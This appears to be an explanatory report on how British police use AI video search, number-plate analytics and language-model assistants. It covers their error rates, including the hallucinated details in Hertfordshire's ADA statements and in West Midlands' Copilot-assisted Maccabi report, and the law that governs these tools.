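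A common way to compare two lists is to multiply them number by number and add up the results. Here is an invented example with three numbers in each list:

| | List | Calculation | Similarity to the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | | |
| Track A | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Track B | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.48 |

Developers scale the lists so that two identical ones score 1. Track A scores 0.96, so it ranks well above track B and the officer sees it first. The score measures how similar the network's numbers for the track and the query are. It does not mean there is a 96 per cent chance that track A shows the suspect, because the network might give similar numbers to any two men in grey hoodies.

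### Where facial recognition comes in

Police facial recognition also turns pictures into lists of numbers, but it compares a face with a collection of stored faces, and the result can be a name. The Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* for searches of recorded images describes comparing them with approved reference libraries, often to identify an unknown person. Basic video search compares footage with a description or with other footage and returns a time and a place, such as when someone in a red coat passed a particular camera.

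The Metropolitan Police made this distinction when it sought a product. The Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime's *Video Analytics CCTV* (2022), the decision that let the force approach suppliers, specified a tool that would search for objects by features such as shape, size and colour. The tool would not need facial recognition, and a person would review any images it found.

The force also knew that many products offered "clustering", in which the user picks a face and the software finds everywhere else it appears in the footage. The decision acknowledges that this is a form of facial recognition, even though nobody compares the face with a police database. The force did not ask for clustering and wanted to be able to switch it off.

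Suppliers now sell the functions together. Forensic Focus' *CCTV Review Under Pressure* (2026) describes a product from Semantics 21 that searches for faces and vehicles, reads number plates and blurs sensitive details. Two forces that say they use video search may therefore be using different functions, and a force could start searching by face without buying anything new.

An officer can also combine the two by hand, finding a clip with video search and then sending a still of the suspect's face for facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested a Cognitec face-matching algorithm that police use and found that it was biased. The UK government says police are confident that training and working practices protect the public from this bias, but it has asked the police inspectorate to check. The test covered only face matching, so it doesn't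 show whether searches by clothing or build are also biased.

### A search of 50,000 tracks

As an invented example, suppose detectives have 400 hours of footage of a town centre, which the software has turned into 50,000 tracks. The suspect is in ten of them. The software has a recall of 90 per cent, so it finds nine. It also wrongly matches 1 per cent of the other 49,990 tracks, which adds about 500. Only nine of the 509 tracks on the resulting list show the suspect, so precision is under 2 per cent even though the false-match rate is only 1 per cent.

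This would still be a great help. At 30 seconds per clip, an officer could check the whole list in a little over four hours, compared with 400 hours to watch all the footage at normal speed. Most of the nine should also be near the top of the list.

The force can shorten the list by demanding a closer match, but it will probably lose some of the correct clips:

| Invented example | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
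| --- | --- | --- |
| False-match rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Clips of the suspect found | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong clips | 500 | 50 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 12% |
| Time to check them all | 4 hours 15 minutes | 29 minutes |

Even at the stricter setting, seven out of eight clips show somebody else. The software picked these 50 people because they look most like the suspect, so the officer has to tell apart the people who are hardest to tell apart. A tired officer with a good description and a list headed "matches" could easily settle on the wrong person. A match is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a bank payment, a phone record or a witness who knows the man.

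A burglary case from Cumbria Constabulary shows how this should work. The offender used a stolen bank card at a newsagent, where CCTV showed him in a black fleece. Thousands of people own a black fleece, but police arrested a suspect and recovered one with the same rip near the armpit as the fleece in the footage. He pleaded guilty. Searching for black fleeces can narrow down the footage, but the rip and the card are much better evidence of the wearer's identity.

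The tenth clip, which the software missed, may matter more than the other nine. Suppose a man accused of a stabbing says he was waiting for a bus half a mile away. If he is right, a camera near the stop may have recorded him. An officer who watched the whole recording would have a fair chance of seeing him, but one who searched it with the software and got no result might conclude that he was never there. The prosecution would have to disclose a clip that clears him, but that duty doesn't help him if nobody has found the clip.

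Checking a random sample of the rejected clips would not solve this, because a sample of 500 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a single missed clip among 49,491 rejected tracks. It is safer to watch the footage in full for the few places and minutes that would decide the case.

The 90 per cent figure also overstates the share of appearances the software finds, because it counts only people who made it into a track. If the software detects 95 per cent of the suspect's appearances and then finds 90 per cent of those, it finds 85.5 per cent of the total (0.95 × 0.90). Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports the same concern from researchers at Northumbria University, who warn that when police chain several AI systems together, each can inherit and compound the previous one's errors.

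### Clothes, light and skin tone

Most searches rely heavily on clothes, which people can change. Computer scientists call the task of finding the same person on another camera *person re-identification*. In 2022 Xinqian Gu and colleagues tested a method designed to pay less attention to clothing on a public set of pictures of 71 people. The method's first choice was right every time when a person wore the same clothes in both pictures, and 55 per cent of the time when they had changed. Newer methods do better, but people who change their clothes are still much harder to follow.

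That test also used fairly clear pictures of a small number of people. Street cameras are often high on a wall, dirty or set to record at low quality to save storage. A navy coat can look black under one street lamp and brown under another, and many cameras switch to infrared at night and record no colour. A supplier's results from a bright shopping centre may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on footage from an unlit car park.

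There is less evidence on skin tone. Some of it comes from research on driverless cars, which use the same kind of software to detect pedestrians. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, then at Georgia Tech, found that standard detectors were worse at finding pedestrians with darker skin, and that night-time conditions and obstructions did not explain the gap. Xinyue Li and colleagues later tested eight detectors and found the clearest gap by age. The detectors missed children much more often than adults, which matters because suppliers promote AI video search for finding lost children.

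A detector that misses people with darker skin would make it harder to find black suspects and footage that clears them. False matches could also fall more heavily on black people. If an officer searches with a picture of a black teenager in a black tracksuit, the most similar tracks will probably show other black teenagers in tracksuits, whom police might then visit. How often either problem occurs with the products British police use is unknown. By early December 2026, no published test had been found that broke down those products' errors by skin tone, clothing or image quality.

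### Is search really 60 per cent faster?

British police and their suppliers have published several impressive results, all about speed:

| Where | Footage | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two unnamed forces, by January 2026 | Not stated | Search 60 per cent faster |
| Metropolitan Police, 23 major investigations | Over 16,000 hours | 454 officer days saved |
| Kidnapping case cited at the PoliceAI launch | 800 hours | Reviewed in 3 hours |
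| Kidnapping case in Cumbria | 1,200 hours | Suspect found in under an hour |

The first is the claim from the Marsh interview. Nobody outside can check it, because the names of the two forces, the product and the test method do not appear to be public. It is also unclear what the figure means. Biometric Update wrote that the system speeds up searches by 60 per cent. That could mean that a ten-hour task now takes four hours, or that officers get through 60 per cent more footage in an hour, in which case the task would take six and a quarter hours, a saving of under 40 per cent. McCaffrey wrote that it was 60 per cent quicker "than anything before", which could mean watching by eye or using older software. The 60 per cent saving in Katz's letter to peers is a separate figure, for redaction.

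Rowley gave a more specific figure in a speech that Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported on 24 June. He said the savings average about 20 officer days per investigation, each involving around 700 hours of footage.

The saving of 454 days is less dramatic than it sounds. With the 7.5-hour shifts that the Home Office uses in its own estimates, it comes to about 3,400 hours, or roughly 13 minutes for every hour of footage. Watching all 16,000 hours at normal speed would have taken more than 2,100 officer days. Either the software saved only about a fifth of that time or, more likely, the force compared it with detectives' usual practice of skipping, fast-forwarding and concentrating on the hours that matter. If they used to get through footage at nearly three times normal speed, a saving of 454 days would be about 60 per cent, the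 same as Marsh's figure. Rowley did not explain the comparison, so this is only a guess.

The savings may also be smaller outside major investigations, which have the most footage. Marsh hopes that easier searches will "lower the bar" for using them, presumably to include thefts and minor assaults. Victims of those crimes would gain, since police now close many such cases without viewing much footage. But an officer with 20 thefts to handle has less time to question a plausible match than a murder team, which also has strong reasons to check every lead.

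*Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024), a blog post for the company BriefCam, describes how officers used the company's software to find the suspect in the Cumbrian case. A fast but imperfect search is well suited to a kidnapping, because one good clip might save a life even if the software misses many others. Recall, the share of relevant clips that the software finds, becomes much more important months later, when lawyers need to know everything the footage contains.

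### Who has measured the errors?

None of the four results in the table came with a figure for precision or recall. The Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime said that choosing a supplier would allow the Metropolitan Police to look into "precision and recall" and so decide whether a product was lawful to use. In September 2025 the force still listed video searching among its planned uses of new technology, in a procurement notice on Find a Tender. Rowley gave no results from any accuracy check when he announced the 454 days.

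The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* is the main official study. It looks at costs, time saved, problems with introducing the tools and effects on investigations in three forces that run the software in different ways. It includes the time needed to load the footage, which the headline figures may leave out. Its stated aims do not include measuring how often the software misses people or picks the wrong ones. The College expected to finish in April 2026, but no results had been found by early December.

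PoliceAI, which has CCTV analysis among its first-year priorities, might do better. When it launched, the government promised independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias, modelled on those of live facial recognition. By early December, no test results for video search had been found. The Northumbria researchers want independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition, and video search would be a good first candidate.

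The test would not be difficult. Volunteers of different ages, builds and skin tones could walk past ordinary street cameras at known times, by day and at night, sometimes changing their coats. Testers could then count the appearances each product missed. They could also use old cases in which detectives had already watched all the footage. A force would learn from either method which searches it can trust and which footage it still needs to watch.

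### Searching a whole network

Rowley wants to automate the collection of footage as well. Officers could then search hundreds of cameras at once, but the number of false matches would grow with the amount of footage. In the earlier example, searching 5 million tracks instead of 50,000 would produce about 50,000 wrong clips, which would take over 400 hours to check. Searching a whole city is therefore useful only if officers can narrow the search by time and place, or are looking for something much more distinctive than a coat.

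Number plates are distinctive, and police already have a national network of cameras that read them. Wilding and Hymas report in *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Telegraph, that the network has more than 12,000 fixed cameras and nearly 1,900 mobile ones, which together record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. Until recently, police mostly used the cameras to get an alert when a known car passed or to check whether it had been near a crime.

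A newer tool, which the British company Faculty helped to develop, searches records that an analyst has exported from the national system and uploaded. It looks for vehicles whose journeys are unusual or resemble those of "county lines" gangs, which move drugs from cities to smaller towns. According to Contracts Finder's *NPCC ANPR Analytics Tool* (2026), the official notice of Faculty's latest contract, analysts then put together intelligence packs for local police on people whom officers might stop and search.

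The Faculty tool is closer to predictive policing than to video search. It starts with everyone's journeys in the uploaded data and picks out drivers who look suspicious, whereas a detective searching video for a black fleece already has a crime and a description. Many innocent people make odd trips. For example, a carer and a drug dealer might both drive to the same seaside town twice a week and stay for an hour.

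False matches are again a problem, because gangs use so few of the vehicles in the data. Suppose the data covers a million vehicles and gangs use 500 of them. If the software flags 60 per cent of those and one in a thousand of the rest, it flags 300 gang vehicles and about 1,000 others, so more than three-quarters of the drivers it flags are innocent. A false match here could lead to a roadside stop, whereas one in video search usually wastes 30 seconds of an officer's time. Analysts can rule out some of the innocent drivers first if they have other information about them.

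The regional organised crime unit for north-west England tried the tool in 2022, and units in Yorkshire and the Humber and the south-east joined in 2024. According to the Contracts Finder notice, the first trial led to "significant increases" in the success rate of stops and searches related to county lines, but the notice gives no figures. Faculty's new contract, worth £527,497.50, pays for more machine learning between 20 July and 31 December 2026. The work is meant to produce region-specific results and the evidence for a decision on national adoption.

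Chris Todd, the chief constable who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, told Wilding and Hymas that the tool used a very small subset of the camera data, was not connected to the national system and had an ethics panel. According to the police's own data protection assessment, it might collect millions of registrations. Both can be true, since even 1 per cent of a day's records is a million sightings.

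The campaign group Big Brother Watch fears that police will extend the tool from drug gangs to much less serious crimes. The documents mention using it for other types of crime, and Todd said police might consider this if the pilot succeeded. In the United States, a product from the camera company Flock already goes further. According to a WIRED investigation described in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), it lets officers search for people by how they move around, without a number plate, a name or even a crime to investigate.

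A higher success rate for stops would be a good sign, but it covers only the searches officers chose to carry out. Before adopting the tool nationally, police chiefs would also need to know how many innocent drivers it flagged, what happened to them, and whether experienced analysts with the same data would have chosen better cars to stop. The region-specific results could also reflect a feedback loop if police already stop more cars on some roads than on others.

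## What do AI assistants do for officers, and how do they go wrong?

An AI assistant gives an officer text, rather than a clip to watch as a video search does, and a false statement in that text reads just like a true one. To check a statement, the officer has to go back to the law, record or recording behind it, which may take more time than the assistant saved.

British police forces are trying out AI assistants at incident scenes, in case preparation and in control rooms. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 police tasks that language models could take on within five years, and many of these are already being trialled.

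### How an assistant writes an answer

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given everything in front of it. It learned what is likely from a huge collection of general text, so its knowledge of English criminal law may be patchy or out of date. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to use general commercial models, with little or no retraining on police material. Developers therefore supply the facts separately, with a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*:

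1. Software cuts the law, guidance or case records into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, much as video search does with pictures.
2. It does the same with the officer's question and finds the passages with the most similar lists.
3. It puts the question and those passages into one prompt, with an instruction such as "answer only from this material".
4. The model writes a reply, often with links to the passages.

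This makes invented answers, known as *hallucinations*, less common, but they can still occur because the search may miss the right passage or the model may misuse it.

For example, an officer might be outside a house after a neighbour reported shouting. Nobody answers the door, so she asks the assistant whether she can go in without a warrant. The search correctly finds section 17 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which allows entry to save "life or limb", but the assistant replies that she may enter if she is concerned for someone's welfare. The High Court ruled in *Syed v DPP* (2010) that such concern is not enough, so she may enter unlawfully if she relies on the reply. The error could be hard to spot because the reply sounds like a fair paraphrase and links to the right section.

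The assistant can also give the wrong answer by accurately summarising outdated guidance that is still in the library.

### Advice at the scene and in the control room

In January, when Marsh gave his interview, Greater Manchester officers were already testing an assistant that gives them legal advice at domestic abuse calls. No figures for its accuracy or the time it saves had emerged by early December 2026.

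Domestic abuse is a difficult first use for an AI assistant. An officer may have minutes to decide whether to arrest a man in the next room, and correcting a bad decision the next morning is too late if he has attacked his partner overnight. But without the assistant, the officer would usually rely on memory or call a busy sergeant, not a lawyer. A fair test would put the same questions, with known answers, to officers with and without the assistant.

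Humberside Police has tried something similar with the company Coeus Software in Project Moriarty, which gave officers procedural guidance through an app on their mobile devices. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Humberside Police and Coeus Software publish innovative AI trial results*, preliminary modelling suggests that one force could save over 23,000 officer hours a year, the working time of about 13 people. This saving is a projection by the force and its supplier, not a measurement.

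Control rooms use AI to transcribe calls and to sort those made to 101, the non-emergency number, so that calls meant for another service are sent there. The UK government does not currently support using AI to answer 999 calls. Treating the two lines differently is sensible, but some people report emergencies to 101. A woman who rings 101 about "a noise next door" may be hearing an assault, in which case the software would make a serious mistake by sending her to the council's noise team. The number of urgent calls the software misses therefore matters more than the average time it saves.

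### Summaries, transcripts and disclosure

The government mostly hopes to use assistants for paperwork. Besides the case-file and disclosure assistants on PoliceAI's list, it has funded trials of software that summarises case files. *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries that support charging decisions among the likely uses. An error in such a summary could affect whether someone goes to court.

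Transcription accounts for one of the larger reported time savings. The Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme, a national police programme against crimes such as trafficking, has reportedly used it to save 33,000 investigator hours, about 18 years of full-time work. Officers can check a transcript fairly easily against the recording. But one wrong word, such as "did" for "didn't", can reverse what a witness said, and the number of hours saved doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

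Summaries are harder to check because the worst error may be an omission. An officer might read in a summary that a witness saw the suspect run from a shop, but not that the witness had first picked out a different man.

Disclosure assistants have the hardest task. They have to find anything that could weaken the prosecution or help the accused, and a single phone may hold tens of thousands of messages. Software can easily find messages that mention the victim, but it may miss "lovely to see you last night", which matters only because the accused says he was somewhere else at the time of the crime. High recall is therefore essential, but no recall figure for a British disclosure assistant had been found by early December.

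### Hertfordshire measured errors as well as time

The most informative British trial concerned witness statements. Officers at Hertfordshire Constabulary interview some victims of domestic abuse by video call. An assistant called ADA transcribed the audio, then took two or three minutes to draft a statement for the officer to correct and the victim to sign. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied the first version for the Open University in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*.

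The drafts had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as statements written by officers. But the error log also recorded details that nobody had given in the interview, including:

- a woman's height and hair colour
- a man's "known history of violence"
- the time of a threat, "around 18:00"
- clear weather and an unobstructed view during incidents that the victim had witnessed

The last of these could be especially damaging, because courts consider the lighting and the witness's view when they decide whether to believe an identification. The model may have added these details because police statements often include them.

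Calder and colleagues explain that an invented detail may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It may also damage a strong case, because the jury may stop trusting the witness if the defence spots it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared drafts with statements officers had written from the same interviews. In one case of attempted strangulation, the officer gave the date, while ADA's draft had only "a Sunday morning". For another incident, the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone from the woman's hand as she called 999, but in the draft he took it and ended the call. The only way to know which was right would be to check the recording. The draft also used phrases few people would say, such as "ceased his attempt", and a barrister could ask the woman in court whether the words were hers.

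ADA also made the work slower, according to the force's own figures:

| | Extra time on the call | Extra time on paperwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that led to an investigation | 6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Incidents that were not crimes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

Across all incidents, the average increase was 18.5 minutes, which would add 43 to 67 minutes of work to a shift. Yet most officers who had used ADA told the researchers that it sped up statements. They may have noticed how fast the draft appeared and paid less attention to how long they spent correcting it, so surveys of users are poor evidence of time saved.

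The result might not hold for later versions, and a second version was ready for trials by the time the evaluation came out in March 2025. The officers were still learning, and the developers were still fixing faults. For most of their language tests, the researchers compared only 14 AI statements with eight human ones. Some of the longer calls may also have been more thorough.

Some officers did benefit. One with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving and found it easier to build rapport with victims when not typing. But the interviewees agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA, because they know what a statement has to prove and can see what is missing. Officers who most need help with writing may therefore be the least able to correct ADA's drafts.

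The drafts also create work later. If a case goes to court, the police have to tell prosecutors about the earlier versions, which the researchers expected to add at least three documents per case.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, considered Aston Villa's home match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police recommended barring the visiting fans, and the group agreed on 16 October. After strong public criticism, the group asked the force for a written report and met again on 24 October.

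The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, as a quick check would have shown. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos at home that evening.

Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies in the report. Most concerned disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. These are four of the eight:

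| Claim by West Midlands Police | What Cooke found |
| --- | --- |
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

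An interviewee from the force told Cooke's team that the West Ham claim was "an AI hallucination" from a Microsoft Copilot search. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but it doesn't identify all of them. The chief constable called one of the Amsterdam claims, the figure of 5,000 officers, a "professional assumption".

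The timing helps show how far AI caused the ban. The invented match appeared only in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group's decision. But the force's letter to the group on 10 October already included some material from an AI search. Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, though Cooke thought the commanders would have had them in mind.

Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. The force had come to see Maccabi's fans as the main danger, and gave less prominence to intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against the fans. Copilot's errors fitted that view, and nobody corrected them. The force's intelligence commander did not help prepare the report, and some of its contents never went through the intelligence unit that should have verified them.

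The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice gave MPs the wrong explanation. On 1 December he denied that the West Ham claim came from an AI search and attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee to correct this and apologise. According to a speech in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force had been considering AI but had not yet authorised it. Guildford may therefore have been describing the force's policy rather than its actual practice.

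The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

Cooke's letter appeared on 14 January, and that day the Home Secretary told the Commons that the force's misleading communications included the chief constable's own evidence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Guildford had retired by 16 January. The IOPC (2026), which investigates serious allegations against police, said his departure would not end its interest in him, and it opened an investigation days later.

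In August the IOPC (2026) announced that Guildford, another senior officer and a member of staff may have committed gross misconduct, and that two more senior officers were under investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. No outcome had been made public by early December.

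### The Derbyshire investigation

Derbyshire Constabulary is investigating whether one of its officers perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidence in several cases. When the case became public in June 2026, the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Murphy-Johns (2026) reported in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’* that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting courts and defence teams that the officer's conduct might have affected.

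*Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 25 August 2026) gave more details. The officer is a suspended detective who allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways that would influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. The detective is presumed innocent. Prosecutors had brought no charges by 25 August, and no later charge or outcome was publicly known by early December.

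If the allegation is true, the chatbot did what the detective wanted, so a more accurate model would not have helped. A complete record of the detective's instructions would help investigators and could also clear the detective.

### Assistants built on joined police data

An AI assistant can explain the law using only a library of documents, but to answer a question like "who does this man spend time with?" it needs records about people, which police often keep in separate databases. The American company Palantir sells software for joining such databases, including a platform called Foundry, and is working with British police on tools to analyse phone data and intelligence.

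Joining records creates errors that are hard to see. For example, if the software treats a father and son who share a name and address as one person, an assistant could report that the father has an arrest for drug dealing and link to the son's custody record. An officer who follows the link will find a genuine record with the right name and address.

Summaries of intelligence can also make doubtful claims look certain. Police grade intelligence by how reliable the source is, because much of it is rumour. A short summary may present as fact an untested informant's claim that a man keeps a gun. Police could then send armed officers to his home because of that one claim.

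The Metropolitan Police has tested Foundry in a pilot. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examined the force's data protection assessment and found gaps in its treatment of surveillance, transparency and the consultation of staff. Consultation matters to staff because the software can join records about officers as well as suspects. These gaps concern how the force governs the system. No results on how accurately it joins or summarises records had come to light by early December.

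### Why a human check is weaker than it sounds

Police forces usually answer worries about AI assistants by promising that a person will check the output. One Hertfordshire officer pointed out that each statement is checked twice, first by the officer and then by the witness, who reads it before signing. Either check can catch mistakes, particularly in a short, simple account.

But an officer who relies on ADA takes fewer notes, and so depends more on memory to spot invented details. The witness may be exhausted or frightened, and may not think a sentence about the weather is worth querying. Because both read the same fluent text, they may well miss the same plausible errors.

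Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine *automation bias*. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, people using it were more likely to miss the problem than people working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Reading a witness statement is a different task, so the effect may be larger or smaller for police officers. No published study of how many AI errors British officers catch had been found by early December.

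Better software can even weaken the check, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find. In this invented example, the second version of a tool makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but just as many reach the prosecutor:

| Per 1,000 statements | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements with an invented detail | 200 | 40 |
| Share that officers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 20 |

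The August article in Police Professional distinguishes between checking whether a draft looks reasonable and comparing it with the original evidence. Only the comparison is a reliable safeguard, but it takes up some of the time the assistant saved. People also make mistakes without AI. The same article says the invented match was between Maccabi and Aston Villa, but the police report had named West Ham.

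Forces could measure how well their checks work. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether security staff notice them. A force could do the same in training by planting invented details in draft statements and counting how many of those details officers find.

### What PoliceAI and the College have told forces to do

The College of Policing issued national guidance on AI and data ethics in June 2025 (*New technology guidance and APPs published*, 2025), but the guidance did not prevent the errors in Birmingham four months later.

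By late August 2026, PoliceAI had told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, Police Professional reported. Several forces had started using commercial AI for court statements before anyone had fully assessed it, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which cites the Financial Times. Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, stopped some of these projects and said, "We need to slow it down a bit". The pause depends largely on the cooperation of chief constables, who decide which tools to use.

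In August the College and PoliceAI launched an online course on Copilot, which forces can get through a national agreement with Microsoft. The course takes about ten minutes. According to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), users must check the source, sense and likely impact of anything Copilot produces, and they remain accountable for it. They need specific approval to use Copilot for material that forms part of the evidential process.

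The ban on evidential use addresses the kind of conduct alleged in Derbyshire. It might not have covered the West Midlands report, because that was advice to a safety group rather than evidence in a criminal case. The main protection for such a document is the instruction to check, and the force had failed to make even basic checks.

The inspectorate tried to close this gap in its final report in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate told the College to update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and told chief constables to put strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment AI helped produce. It also wants members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI. West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

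PoliceAI's planned public register will describe each tool, its risks and what the force has done about them. The UK government expects every chief constable to complete it. The register should make chief constables more aware of the AI tools their forces have approved, but it would not reveal an unauthorised search by a member of staff.

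## What law governs these tools, and what may change?

No Act of Parliament was written specifically for predictive policing. A chief constable needs no licence or court permission to forecast burglaries or rank suspects, but must obey the general law on privacy, personal data and discrimination. The UK government lists the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018 among the laws that apply when police use AI, but neither sets a minimum accuracy for predictions.

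### Police powers and the right to private life

Police gather much of their information under the common law, the rules that judges have built up in past cases. It gives officers a general power to collect and keep information to prevent and detect crime, unless the method needs specific authority, as searching a house does. The power probably covers making a heat map, compiling a list of suspects or using software to search CCTV recordings that the police already hold.

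The Human Rights Act 1998 limits this power by making Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life, enforceable in British courts. Police may interfere with private life only under rules that are clear and publicly available, and only as far as a purpose such as preventing crime requires. A court will ask, among other things, whether the measure helps to achieve its purpose and whether something less intrusive would have worked. A force could find these questions hard to answer if it can't show that acting on its scores prevents crime.

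The case of John Catt shows how the right applies to police records. Catt was an elderly peace campaigner with no criminal record, and police kept notes in an extremism database about the demonstrations he attended. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the common law allowed this and that keeping the notes was proportionate. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping them breached the right, partly because no rule set a firm limit on how long police could keep them. A force that ranks people therefore needs rules for both adding people to the list and removing them.

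A map interferes with private life much less than a tool that names people, but what officers do in the flagged area may be intrusive. Officers normally need reasonable grounds to suspect a person before searching them, and the official code of practice says a known previous conviction cannot be one of the grounds. A risk score built mainly from old convictions should therefore not justify a search. But an inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may break out in an area can authorise officers to search people there without suspecting them individually. A knife crime forecast could help justify that authorisation.

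### What data protection law requires of a list

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs police use of personal data for law enforcement. A force must have a specific purpose, hold no more data than it needs, keep the data accurate and delete it when the purpose has passed. It must also distinguish, as far as possible, between facts and opinions, and between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and witnesses. The Gangs Violence Matrix mixed up victims and perpetrators, although the ICO judged it under an earlier Act. A model trained on officers' notes, like the one being tested in Liverpool, could easily blur facts and opinions.

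Police may use information about health, ethnicity, religion or sex life only when it is strictly necessary and they meet further conditions. Criminal records do not have this extra protection, so the legal test for using past offences in a model is less strict than the test for using mental health records.

A force must write a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the ICO before the processing begins. It doesn't have to publish the assessment.

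People can ask a force what it holds about them, but the force can refuse if telling them would, for example, damage an investigation. Anyone refused can ask the ICO to check whether the refusal was lawful. This route is useful to people who, like John Pegram, suspect that a force has profiled them, but someone with no such suspicion has no reason to use it.

### What Bridges demands of a force that buys an algorithm

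South Wales Police used live facial recognition on a busy shopping street in Cardiff in December 2017 and outside an arms fair in March 2018. The cameras probably scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, both times. He took the force to court with Liberty's support, lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to choose who went on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not interfere with Article 8 rights. But they held that the two uses were proportionate, so the ruling did not ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it under tighter rules.

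The most important part of *Bridges* for crime prediction concerns the *public sector equality duty*. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It governs only how a force makes a decision, so a force can lawfully adopt a tool that flags one ethnic group more often than another, provided it has properly considered this disparity and the tool does not break the separate ban on discrimination.

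South Wales Police argued that there was no evidence of bias in its software, but it had never tried to find out. The supplier would not reveal what pictures it had used to train the software, because it regarded them as a trade secret. The judges said this might be understandable, but a force can't hand its duty over to a supplier. The force also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges thought this important but not enough, since officers make mistakes too. They ruled that the force had broken the law by failing to make reasonable enquiries about bias, though they did not find that the software was biased.

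A force that buys a crime-prediction model therefore can't rely on the supplier's claims about it. If the supplier won't explain how it built the model, the force needs to test the model itself, pay for an independent test, or choose another product. The ruling seems to have changed what forces do, since South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their face-matching software.

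The judges did not say which test a force should use. This matters because a tool usually can't achieve both equal precision and equal error rates. Avon and Somerset could argue that its bias check app is a reasonable enquiry, but a court might well agree with the auditors at Eticas that comparing average scores is not a test for discrimination.

The duty also doesn't cover poverty, although it covers race, sex, disability, age and several other characteristics. A model that raises a child's score for rent arrears or free school meals is therefore an equality issue only if it affects one of the protected groups differently. Claimants usually enforce the duty through judicial review, which they normally have to start within three months. That is a short time to discover a secret score, find a lawyer and obtain the documents.

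### When an officer reviews the score

Data protection law has stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone. They apply only to a *significant decision*, which now means one that has an adverse legal effect on a person or a similarly serious adverse effect. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed these rules for police from February 2026:

| Significant decisions made by software alone | Before | Since February 2026 |
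| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Banned unless a law required or authorised them | Allowed, with safeguards |
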